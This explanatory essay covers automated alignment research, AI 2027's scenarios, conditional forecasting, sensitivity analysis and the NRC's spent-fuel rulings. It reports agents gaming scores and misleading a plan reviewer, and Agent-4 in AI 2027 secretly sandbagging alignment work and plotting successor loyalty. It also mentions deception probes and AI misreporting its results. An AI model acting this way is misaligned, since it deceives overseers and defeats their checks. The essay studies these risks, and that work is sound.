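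For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, a separate program scored it, and all five agents could see the score before trying again.

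The score was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. If a model resisted 60 per cent of attacks before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Closing 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another gives 30 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

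The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap. For every failure, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen partly for their score on that test still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models were also audited with Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke misbehaviour, and behaved better than the original models for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The audit results are good evidence that the agents did more than learn the tests, because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

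However, the gains did not carry over when agents worked with only one test. The agents needed a varied set of tests, which people had chosen.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

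Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, for good reasons. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents tried repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy ones, so the optimiser's curse inflates it. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better.

In another test, 30 groups of agents that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. This suggests that agents need little help choosing a method for a well-defined problem, but it does not show that they can do without human ideas, because all the groups began by reading research that people had written. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods built on one published approach.

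The part of the experiment closest to the full plan used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, but it was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65 per cent. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of AI capabilities. The experiment therefore supports a single small step of the plan.

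A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, though eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor might have missed some cheating, especially by agents that tried harder to avoid detection.

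### Why "well-characterized" matters

An earlier version on Anthropic's research blog had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the result more accurately by adding the word "well-characterized". A failure is well characterised once people have noticed it, defined it and built good tests for it, which in Bowkis and colleagues' terms turns much of a fuzzy problem into a crisp one.

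All ten failures had reached that stage before the agents started. An overall safety assessment also has to cover failures that nobody has noticed, or that appear only in more capable systems. The ten did not include scheming in the full sense. The deception tests, for example, measured whether a model would state something it knew to be false under pressure, which is much easier to observe than a hidden long-term objective.

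Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that without a test, their agents have nothing to improve. Even the existing tests are only stand-ins for how a model behaves in use, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also expect progress to slow as the problems get harder. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and capabilities might then improve faster than alignment.

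### Research without a score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that had no ready measure of success. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' answers. One question, from researchers at the AI Security Institute, was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when a model's data no longer resembles its training data.

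The agents ran on Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well in Anthropic's experiment. They had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. They completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help on the research. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

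The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first ideas, but gave up the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unused. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and scaled back their claims instead of rethinking the research.

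One of their mistakes would be especially dangerous in a safety assessment. After several failed attempts to build a detector, the agent concluded that a model's internal signals offered no advantage for the task. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Someone would make the same mistake by concluding that a model was safe because a few tests for scheming had found nothing. The agent's own AI reviewer had raised a similar objection, so AI systems may be better at noticing such errors than at avoiding them. But since both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers could judge quality or would have rejected any paper.

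The results do not directly support the worry about undetectable errors, because the graders found the faults easily. However, the graders had spent months on the same questions, an advantage nobody would have when judging an agent's answer to a question people had been unable to solve.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement, which may have influenced the study's design. A second run of the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the result does not seem specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with stronger models, and the failures they found could disappear quickly.

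### Which parts are demonstrated

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) recommends separately tracking the automation of experiments, of conceptual research, and of the direct work of making a particular system more aligned, because the three need different abilities and carry different risks. The evidence is very uneven.

Agents can now run alignment experiments and reduce failures that people know how to measure, although most of the evidence comes from small models and short training runs. There is one early result on a weaker model aligning a stronger one, and the capability gap between the two was very small.

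The evidence that agents can choose what to measure is much weaker. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that when people and agents create new benchmarks together, people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also reports that current research agents are not good enough at finding "hacks", places where a system has gained a score by cheating. An agent that checked its successor's safety tests would need to come up with benchmark ideas and find hacks.

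It is still an assumption that agents can make the final judgement about safety. In their experiments, neither Chen nor Kirgis asked agents to weigh a large body of related evidence and produce a calibrated estimate that a new system was safe. A developer can benefit from automated experiments without making this assumption, as long as people make the judgement themselves and have time to do so. But this would limit the gain in speed. If judgement takes up 20 per cent of the work and agents do the rest a hundred times faster, the whole process is only about 4.8 times faster. To keep up with a much larger acceleration in capabilities, the developer would have to automate the judgement as well or slow capabilities development.

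Developers could test the assumed part before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and checking whether the agents reach the right conclusions. They also suggest testing agents' predictions on sets of related events, and hiding errors in a collection of papers to see which kinds reviewers miss. A poor result would be a clear reason not to hand over the judgement, but a good result would be weaker evidence because these tests only cover questions whose answers somebody already knows.

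## Forecasts that assume safety will work

Nobody knows yet whether AI systems can do the hardest parts of alignment research, but anyone who forecasts the next few years of AI has to assume an answer. When forecasters predict outcomes, such as AI curing diseases, they may assume that a safety measure will prevent harm. They may also predict capabilities on the assumption that developers will never slow down, even when their safeguards fail.

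### When an outcome forecast assumes success

Suppose an assumed measure works with probability 0.6, so that its failure probability q is 0.4. A good outcome follows with probability 0.95 if it works and 0.3 if it does not. The overall probability of a good outcome is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69

A forecaster who assumes the measure works and reports 0.95 has correctly answered a narrower question than the one most readers have in mind. Each increase of 0.1 in q, the probability that the measure fails, lowers the overall figure by 0.065, so the overall figure exceeds 0.9 only if q is below about 0.08.

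Working backwards from success is also misleading. The measure works in 83 per cent of the cases where things go well (0.57 of the 0.69), so someone who asks how things might go well will usually describe a measure that works, although it has only a 60 per cent chance of working. Even if the description of success is accurate, readers can't infer from it how likely success is.

### When a capability forecast assumes that nobody stops

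Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in January 2028, but there is a 40 per cent chance that a safety failure will lead companies or governments to stop development for 18 months. The mean arrival date moves later by 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 months, to August 2028.

In this example, the milestone arrives in January 2028 with probability 60 per cent and in July 2029 with probability 40 per cent. The mean date is August 2028, although the milestone never arrives then, and the median is still January 2028. A forecaster who publishes only a median could therefore ignore the possible stop without changing her answer. If she were unsure of the original date by a couple of years either way, the median would move by about 7 months, as the mean does.

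This calculation assumes that the stop delays the milestone by its full length. The delay would be shorter if researchers kept developing ideas and companies kept building data centres during the stop.

The two forecasts are linked, because people will stop only if they notice the measure has failed. Suppose they notice half of all failures and always stop when they do. Suppose also that the probability of a good outcome is 0.5 after a failure they notice and 0.1 after one they miss, which averages to the 0.3 used above. The chance of a stop is now only 20 per cent, and the mean delay is 3.6 months. If better tests revealed every failure, the overall chance of a good outcome would rise from 0.69 to 0.77, and the mean delay would double to 7.2 months. Anyone who predicts that powerful AI will be both safe and early therefore needs a reason to think the safeguards will work the first time.

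### The endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI could come to surpass people at every task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario. The year in the title was the group's single most likely date, but its median dates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggests thinking of the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one.

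The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a story with two endings that diverge in October 2027. By then, a fictional company called OpenBrain has let an AI system called Agent-4 take over much of its research and cybersecurity. Agent-4 secretly holds back on the alignment research most likely to expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it is thinking about deception, but the probes also give false alarms. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide what to do.

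In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside researchers join the company, catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. OpenBrain then builds a series of replacements, each of which depends on a new assumption:

| Model | Date in the story | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | A model that has to think in English reveals its bad goals in its reasoning |
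| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Researchers find a training method that produces the right goals |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Safer-2 can follow Safer-3's reasoning, although people cannot |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | The safety case for a superintelligence is correct, although AI systems wrote most of it |

The assumption behind Safer-1 already looks weaker than it did in 2025, since OpenAI now reports that it can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. In the story, OpenBrain gets readable reasoning back by accepting a less capable model. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The later rows show a fast version of the chain of handovers that automated alignment research requires. By April 2028 the human researchers cannot keep up, and they know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out too late.

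The ending also depends on political luck. If two committee members had voted the other way, OpenBrain would not have slowed down. The American government then closes the AI projects of five rival companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The extra computing power allows OpenBrain to regain its lead after losing it.

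The race ending of *AI 2027* was written first, as the more plausible continuation. The slowdown ending came from a search for the likeliest way that people could stay in control from the same starting point, which is the backwards reasoning described above. *AI 2027* says that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions", that it is a forecast of how people might muddle through, and that nobody should adopt it as a plan. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is harsher. It finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending and considers the race ending the only realistic path of the two.

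In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does not slow down. Kokotajlo explains in a comment on the LessWrong post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that the company thinks it has solved alignment but has not. Humanity loses control in 2027 and is extinct by 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027*.

OpenBrain's original safeguards fail in both endings. The endings differ in whether people act on incomplete evidence of the failure and whether their second attempt succeeds. To estimate the overall probability of a good outcome, a reader would need the probability that the first safeguards work and, if they fail, the probabilities that people act in time and that the second attempt succeeds. The slowdown ending gives none of these, so it cannot show that a company following the same steps would probably succeed. Yet according to AI 2027, Anthropic, OpenAI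 and many others seem to be aiming for something like this ending. If so, some developers are planning around it much as governments plan around scenarios with large amounts of carbon removal.

### From a forecast to a recommendation

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a different kind of scenario, *AI 2040*, which describes what the group thinks should happen and calls it Plan A. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but American and Chinese action delays it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries scale up slowly under an international deal. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, explain that the extra decade is meant to allow time to solve alignment and to keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

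Plan A relies on a political agreement that nobody has reached, and much less on researchers solving alignment in a few months. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, shows how hard reaching such an agreement could be. In it, American and Chinese diplomats consider a mutual slowdown in December 2027, and engineers on both sides believe they could verify one by monitoring chips. The talks fail because neither government trusts the other or wants to be seen giving in. A reader commenting on the announcement of Plan A objects that the plan leaves its political assumptions implicit, above all that by 2028 political leaders will think about AI much as the AI safety community does. The verified slowdown is therefore also an assumption, and even if it happens, ten years may not be enough to solve alignment.

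### Forecasts at full speed

The group also publishes regular forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that they had not made clear whether these forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, such as government intervention. Their supporting documents implied that the forecasts did, but the group had not thought much about it, and some members had assumed no such delays. Since August 2026, all their forecasts have been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. They consider this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

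That choice is reasonable for a group whose expertise is in technical trends, and it lets readers add their own view of the politics. But the forecast still depends on alignment. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead thinks it plausible that alignment, together with what he calls "epistemics", will be the bottleneck to fully automating coding. An AI programmer that misreports its results saves its employer less time, whether or not anyone decides to slow down. Halstead notes that the current trend already reflects such problems, but he thinks it could slow if they prove harder to fix than gaps in technical skill.

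Real slowdowns also affect the data used for forecasting. The group estimates that AI has advanced at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and one of its methods is to extrapolate from that figure. At 75 per cent, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. If pauses become common, the observed pace will fall below what is technically feasible, and any forecast that extrapolates from it without a correction will include an unstated amount of delay.

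OpenAI slowed some of its training in the same month as the update, so the forecast's condition was arguably broken almost immediately. A short slowdown at one company barely affects a forecast that is uncertain by years. It matters more as evidence that a longer stop is possible, because a reader needs the probability of a longer stop to turn the group's forecast into an unconditional one.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a looser condition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A few weeks' pause at one company would break the August condition but probably not this one. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before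 2028.

They changed their minds mainly because of a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

The same post urges companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development. This is consistent with its forecast, since a prediction of what will happen without a pause can be a reason for having one. But it is easy to leave out the condition that no pause happens. The post's full title includes the phrase "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", without that condition. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.) Mother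 Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a nearly identical sentence from Kokotajlo, also without the condition.

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He adds that timelines will get longer if companies or governments limit the pace, but he does not say whether his figure allows for this. It is therefore unclear how much of his disagreement with the group is about technology rather than the chance of a slowdown.

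The technical forecast can also be disputed. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report, so few outsiders can check it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is completing much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* and similar forecasts predicted, and that the gap is growing. He bases this on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. If he is right, the dates forecast for development without a slowdown are too early.

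### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of what AI companies will do may affect what they do. To use invented figures again, suppose that people take more precautions the more worrying a forecast is, so that the true chance of a disaster is

0.4 − 0.5f

where f is the chance that the forecaster publishes. If she publishes nothing, the chance is 0.4. If she publishes 0.4, it falls to 0.2, and her forecast turns out to be twice too high. The only figure that stays correct after publication is 0.4 / 1.5, or about 0.27, and to find it she would have to know exactly how her readers will react. A conditional forecast avoids the problem, because "0.4 if nobody takes extra precautions" is correct however they react.

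The AI Futures Project would like *AI 2027* to work this way. It hopes the events in the scenario will not happen, and it published advice on how to prevent them. A fan-made wiki page on *AI 2027* quotes Alexander's hope that researchers considering "neuralese", a way for models to think without using human language, will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in the story.

A scenario can also make the events it describes more likely. A company that reads about a close race with a ruthless rival may decide that slowing down is too risky. The scenario might even influence AI models, since developers train them on writing from the internet. *AI 2027* remarks that science-fiction tropes seem to show up in real AI behaviour. The AI Futures Project nevertheless published a post in July 2025 titled *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

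None of this establishes that *AI 2027* has changed any company's decisions, in either direction.

### What a conditional forecast should contain

A reader can use a conditional forecast properly only if it includes:

1. A condition that an outsider could check, such as "no leading company halts its largest training runs for more than three months before 2028".
2. The probability that the condition will hold.
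3. A forecast for the case where it holds and another for the case where it does not.
4. The overall figure that follows from these.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 55 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if there is no such halt, and a 10 per cent chance if there is one. She puts the chance of no halt at 70 per cent. Her overall figure is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 42 per cent. She can therefore truthfully say that the AI researcher will probably arrive by then if nobody halts, even though her overall forecast is that it probably will not.

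A forecaster who predicts what will happen "if there is no halt" should also explain what she means by "if". Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that without a halt the milestone arrives in 2027 with probability 80 per cent in the fast case and 10 per cent in the slow one. If some rule made a halt impossible, the chance would be 45 per cent. But people are more likely to call a halt when progress is alarmingly fast, say with probability 50 per cent in the fast case and 10 per cent in the slow one. Progress is therefore slow in most of the futures where nobody happens to call a halt, and the chance across all futures without a halt is only 35 per cent. A forecast of progress "as fast as is technically feasible" is closer to the 45 per cent figure, but someone who checks the forecast only in years without a halt will be measuring the 35 per cent figure.

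A forecast can also depend on conditions hidden in the wording of the question. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus normally resolve questions about when a kind of AI will arrive by what actually happens, so forecasters have to allow for pauses and new laws unless the question excludes them. Surveys sometimes ask instead for the expected year of arrival, assuming the technology arrives at all. If a panel gives the technology a 70 per cent chance of arriving this century, and a median year of 2045 if it does, the panel's overall chance of arrival by 2045 is only 35 per cent. The panel's median, a platform's median and a full-speed forecast from the AI Futures Project are answers to different questions, so they are not directly comparable.

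If the condition fails, nobody can score the main forecast, and a forecaster could use this to excuse any miss. Forecasters can guard against this by also predicting things that people can check sooner. The AI Futures Project, for example, grades *AI 2027* against events. In August 2026 it conceded that the consolidation of China's AI projects, which the scenario predicted for mid-2026, had probably not happened, and that its biggest error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI.

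## Testing how far a plan depends on the measure

A reader of a conditional forecast knows that the result depends on a condition, but not how much the result would change if the condition failed. Planners can find out through *sensitivity analysis*, in which they change an assumption, rework the plan and compare the results.

The earlier example, in which a planner leaves a share x of a hazard to a later measure, is simple enough to test by hand. Dealing with the rest now costs 100(1 − x)². In present value, the later measure costs 18x if it works, and the damage costs 240x if it fails. A planner who assumes the measure will work chooses x = 0.91 and expects a total cost of 17.2.

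### Removing the measure

The simplest test is to remove the measure, but the result depends on when the planner removes it. If she removes it before planning, she sets x = 0 and deals with the whole hazard now, at a cost of 100. If she removes it after acting on her plan, she has dealt with only 9 per cent of the hazard, and the cost is 219.2.

The figure of 100 shows how useful the measure would be, since one certain to work would save her 82.8. The 219.2 shows the danger of counting on it. Climate modellers who excluded carbon capture did so before planning, so their runs gave only the equivalent of the 100. An AI company would need to ask both what it would build if automated alignment research never became reliable and what would happen if it discovered this after building systems that needed it.

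Removing an assumption also shows whether the plan depends on it. Here, the best x falls from 0.91 to zero. The test does not show how much to rely on a measure that might work.

### Varying one input

The planner can test how far the plan depends on the measure by varying the failure probability q and recalculating the best x each time. With the original damage, the best x is 1 − (18 + 222q)/200, or zero if that is negative.

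| q | Best x, original damage | Best x, damage ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.82 or more | 0 | 0 |

With the original damage, the best x falls slowly as q rises, and she should rely somewhat on the measure until q reaches 0.82. If the damage is ten times larger, she should stop relying on it once q reaches 0.076. If the damage is a hundred times larger, the limit is about 0.008.

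Knowing the size of the loss can therefore matter more than knowing q exactly. Suppose the planner knows only that q is between 0.1 and 0.3. With the original damage, the best x is between 0.58 and 0.80, so a better estimate of q would help her a little. With ten times the damage, the best x is zero across the whole range, so a better estimate wouldn't change her choice. Estimates of a catastrophe's size can differ far more than estimates of q. Two experts might disagree by a factor of three about how likely a safeguard is to fail, and by a factor of a thousand about how many people would die.

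A large enough estimate of the loss can rule out almost any reliance on an unproven measure, so the planner should question that estimate as hard as she questions q. The result also assumes that she can remove the whole hazard now for 100. For some AI hazards, the only way to do that may be not to build the system, and that figure should then include the benefits she gives up.

### When delay, cost and failure move together

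Varying one input at a time can make a plan look safer than it is. For example, three things might go wrong with the plan that is best at q = 0.2, with x = 0.69. The measure could cost three times as much as expected, it could arrive after a quarter of the damage has happened, or q could turn out to be 0.5.

| What changes | Average cost of the plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.7 |
| Higher cost | 72.5 |
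| Delay | 85.8 |
| Higher q | 98.6 |
| Any two of these | 105.7 to 119.3 |
| All three | 131.7 |

Dealing with the whole hazard now would cost 100. The plan is better than that option after any one setback but worse after any two, so a planner who tested each setback separately would wrongly conclude that her plan was safe.

Setbacks like these often share a cause. If a technical problem is harder than people thought, the solution will probably be late, expensive and less likely to work. If each setback had a 20 per cent chance, all three would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if they were independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they always happened together.

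Andrea Saltelli, a leading developer of sensitivity methods, makes a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. With two inputs, the possible combinations form a square, and the tests stay within the circle that fits inside it, which covers 79 per cent of the area. With ten inputs, the corresponding ball fills only 0.25 per cent of the space. The tests miss the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once.

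*Global* sensitivity methods vary all the inputs together. The analyst gives each input a range, runs the model for many random combinations, and works out how much of the variance in the results comes from each input. In a small example with four runs, q is 0.1 or 0.3 and the damage is 240 or 2,400, with all four combinations equally likely. The average damage per unit of hazard left for later is 24, 72, 240 or 720. Uncertainty about the size of the damage accounts for 62 per cent of the variance and uncertainty about q for 23 per cent. The other 15 per cent comes from their interaction, since a high q adds more to the average when the damage is large.

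These percentages depend on the ranges. If q could be 0.01 or 0.5 instead, its share would rise to 42 per cent and the damage's share would fall to 30. The standard method also assumes that the inputs are independent. If they share a cause, the analyst has to sample them jointly, and the variance can no longer be divided cleanly among them.

### Searching for the conditions of failure

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making*, which starts from a plan instead of a forecast. The analyst runs the plan under a wide range of conditions, marks the cases in which it fails, and then uses an algorithm to look for a simple description of those cases, a step called *scenario discovery*. A good description includes most of the failures (high coverage), and most of the cases it includes are failures (high density).

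The plan with x = 0.69 is again the example, and it fails if its average cost is above 100. Combining q values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 with damage at half, one, two, five and ten times the original figure gives 25 cases, and the plan fails in 11 of them. "Damage at least five times the original figure" fits ten cases, including nine of the 11 failures, so its coverage is 82 per cent and its density is 90 per cent. "A q of at least 0.3" also fits ten cases but includes only six failures, so its coverage is 55 per cent and its density is 60 per cent.

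The planner can now ask whether anyone can rule out damage five times larger than she assumed, which is easier to answer than what q is. If nobody can, she changes the plan and runs the search again.

The method still requires judgement, since somebody has to choose the ranges and define failure. The plan fails in 11 of the 25 combinations, but this does not mean it has a 44 per cent chance of failing, because nobody has said how likely each combination is.

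### Three decision rules

Once the planner has a set of results, she needs a rule for choosing between plans. Minimising *expected cost* means choosing the plan with the lowest average cost. The *worst-case* rule means choosing the plan whose highest possible cost is lowest. *Minimax regret* means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much more a plan costs than the best plan she could have chosen had she known the outcome in advance.

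| Rule | Best x | Cost if the measure works | Cost if it fails | Average at q = 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.69 | 22.1 | 174.9 | 52.7 | 74.9 |
| Minimax regret | 0.37 | 46.0 | 128.8 | 62.6 | 28.8 |
| Worst case | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82.8 |

The main objection to using expected cost is that it requires q, which is largely a guess for an assumed measure. Expected cost also treats a rare disaster as acceptable if the savings in other cases are large enough, which is harder to defend when the disaster can happen only once or when other people would suffer it.

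Minimax regret can be used without an estimate of q, but it ignores any estimate the planner has. She would choose x = 0.37 whether she thought the measure had a 1 per cent or a 60 per cent chance of failing, although an expected-cost planner would choose 0.37 only if q were about 0.48. The choice can also depend on plans that nobody would adopt. Suppose another plan costs 150 if the measure works and 40 if it fails. Its largest regret is 132.8, so the planner rejects it. But its low cost if the measure fails raises the regret of her other plans in that case, and her choice moves from 0.37 to 0.10.

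The worst-case rule is too cautious when failure is very unlikely. Under it, the planner would pay 100 even if q were one in a million, rather than rely on a measure that would almost certainly save her 82.8. The rule's result also depends on which disasters she thinks of.

The rules disagree much less when the loss is large. With ten times the damage, minimax regret gives x = 0.03, the worst-case rule gives zero, and minimizing expected cost also gives zero for any q above 0.076. A planner facing a loss that large can often choose a plan without first deciding which rule is right.

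### Asking experts for q

An expected-cost planner still needs an estimate of q, and an expert who is asked "will interpretability work?" has to guess what the question means. A better question specifies the test, the date and the system, such as "How likely is it that, by the end of 2028, a scanner will find at least 95 per cent of deliberately planted faults in the most capable model then in use?"

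It also helps to break success into steps. Suppose an expert gives a 90 per cent chance that researchers will build the scanner in time, an 80 per cent chance that it will then work on the most capable models, and an 80 per cent chance that the company will then act on the results. Each step looks likely, but the chance that all three succeed is 58 per cent, so q is 0.42. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each later one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

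Experts should write down a range and their reasons before they hear each other's answers, and then be able to revise them. The organiser can also include some questions with known answers. If an expert's 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only half the time on those questions, her range for q is probably too narrow as well.

Suppose five experts put q at 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the planner finds them equally credible and must decide now, she can use the average, 0.214, because each plan's expected loss rises linearly with q. But publishing only the average would hide the thirtyfold gap between the lowest and highest estimates. If she can wait, such wide disagreement is also a reason to run a test before deciding.

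Often she doesn't need to ask an expert for a number. With ten times the damage, she only needs to know whether q is below 0.076 to decide whether to rely on the measure. An expert who can't tell whether q is 0.2 or 0.3 may still be sure that it isn't below 0.076.

### Reactors licensed in expectation of a repository

For decades, American nuclear regulators relied on the assumption that a repository for spent reactor fuel would open, without testing what would happen if it didn't. Spent fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years, and experts agree that the long-term solution is a repository deep underground. The United States has never opened one for fuel from commercial reactors.

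In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused an environmental group's request to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that their waste could be disposed of safely. But, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014), it stated that it would not continue to license reactors without reasonable confidence that safe disposal would come "in due course". After a court asked how long the fuel at two plants would have to stay there, the NRC turned this confidence into a formal finding, which it then revised twice:

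| Year of finding | When a repository would be available | How long fuel could safely stay in storage after a reactor's licence ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

The dates in the 1984 finding were the years in which the two plants' licences were due to expire, so the NRC was forecasting that a repository would open just when the plants would need it. By 2010 the Department of Energy had moved to abandon Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where it had worked towards a repository for about 20 years, and no other site was under consideration. The phrase "when necessary" removed the last date that events could prove wrong, and with it a possible signpost.

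Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups successfully challenged the 2010 finding under a law that requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their actions. In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Chief Judge Sentelle (2012) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that an agency must consider both the probability of a harm and its consequences. It may skip the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero. "Reasonable assurance" that there would be a repository fell far short of showing that the chance of not having one was effectively zero, yet the NRC had never examined the effects of not having one.

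The NRC replied that it had already published a table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel. But that table was based on having a repository, so it could not show what would happen without one. The judge wrote that the NRC apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

The court found two more faults, both in the NRC's analysis of spent-fuel pools. The NRC had studied the probability of a pool fire but not its consequences. It had also concluded that future leaks would be harmless because past leaks had had small effects, without ruling out that this was luck. The case also shows how a change in one input can change another. As Sentelle noted, the delay to the repository had forced plants to expand their pools and pack the fuel more densely.

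The court did not conclude that storage was unsafe or that nobody would ever build a repository. The law requires an informed decision, not necessarily the best one. Even so, in August 2012 the NRC stopped issuing final licences that depended on the finding, though it continued to review applications.

### The 2014 rule and its fate in court

For its new rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped relying on a single forecast and analysed storage for 60 years after a reactor's licence ends, for 160 years, and for ever. It still thought a repository would most likely be available within the 60 years, but the third case, with no repository at all, was the removal test that the court had found missing. Even in that case, it rated most of the environmental effects of storing fuel at reactors as "small". The exceptions were ordinary waste from rebuilding the storage facilities, which could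 have a moderate effect, and damage to historic sites, which could be large.

When the rule took effect in October 2014, the NRC could approve licences again. Dillon (2014) reported in *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect* that the first renewal gave the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania another 20 years.

The results for permanent storage also depend on the assumption that institutions will keep regulating and maintaining the fuel. Somebody would have to replace the storage casks and the buildings for repacking the fuel about every 100 years for as long as the fuel stayed there. The NRC had removed the repository from its analysis only by assuming that this maintenance would continue forever.

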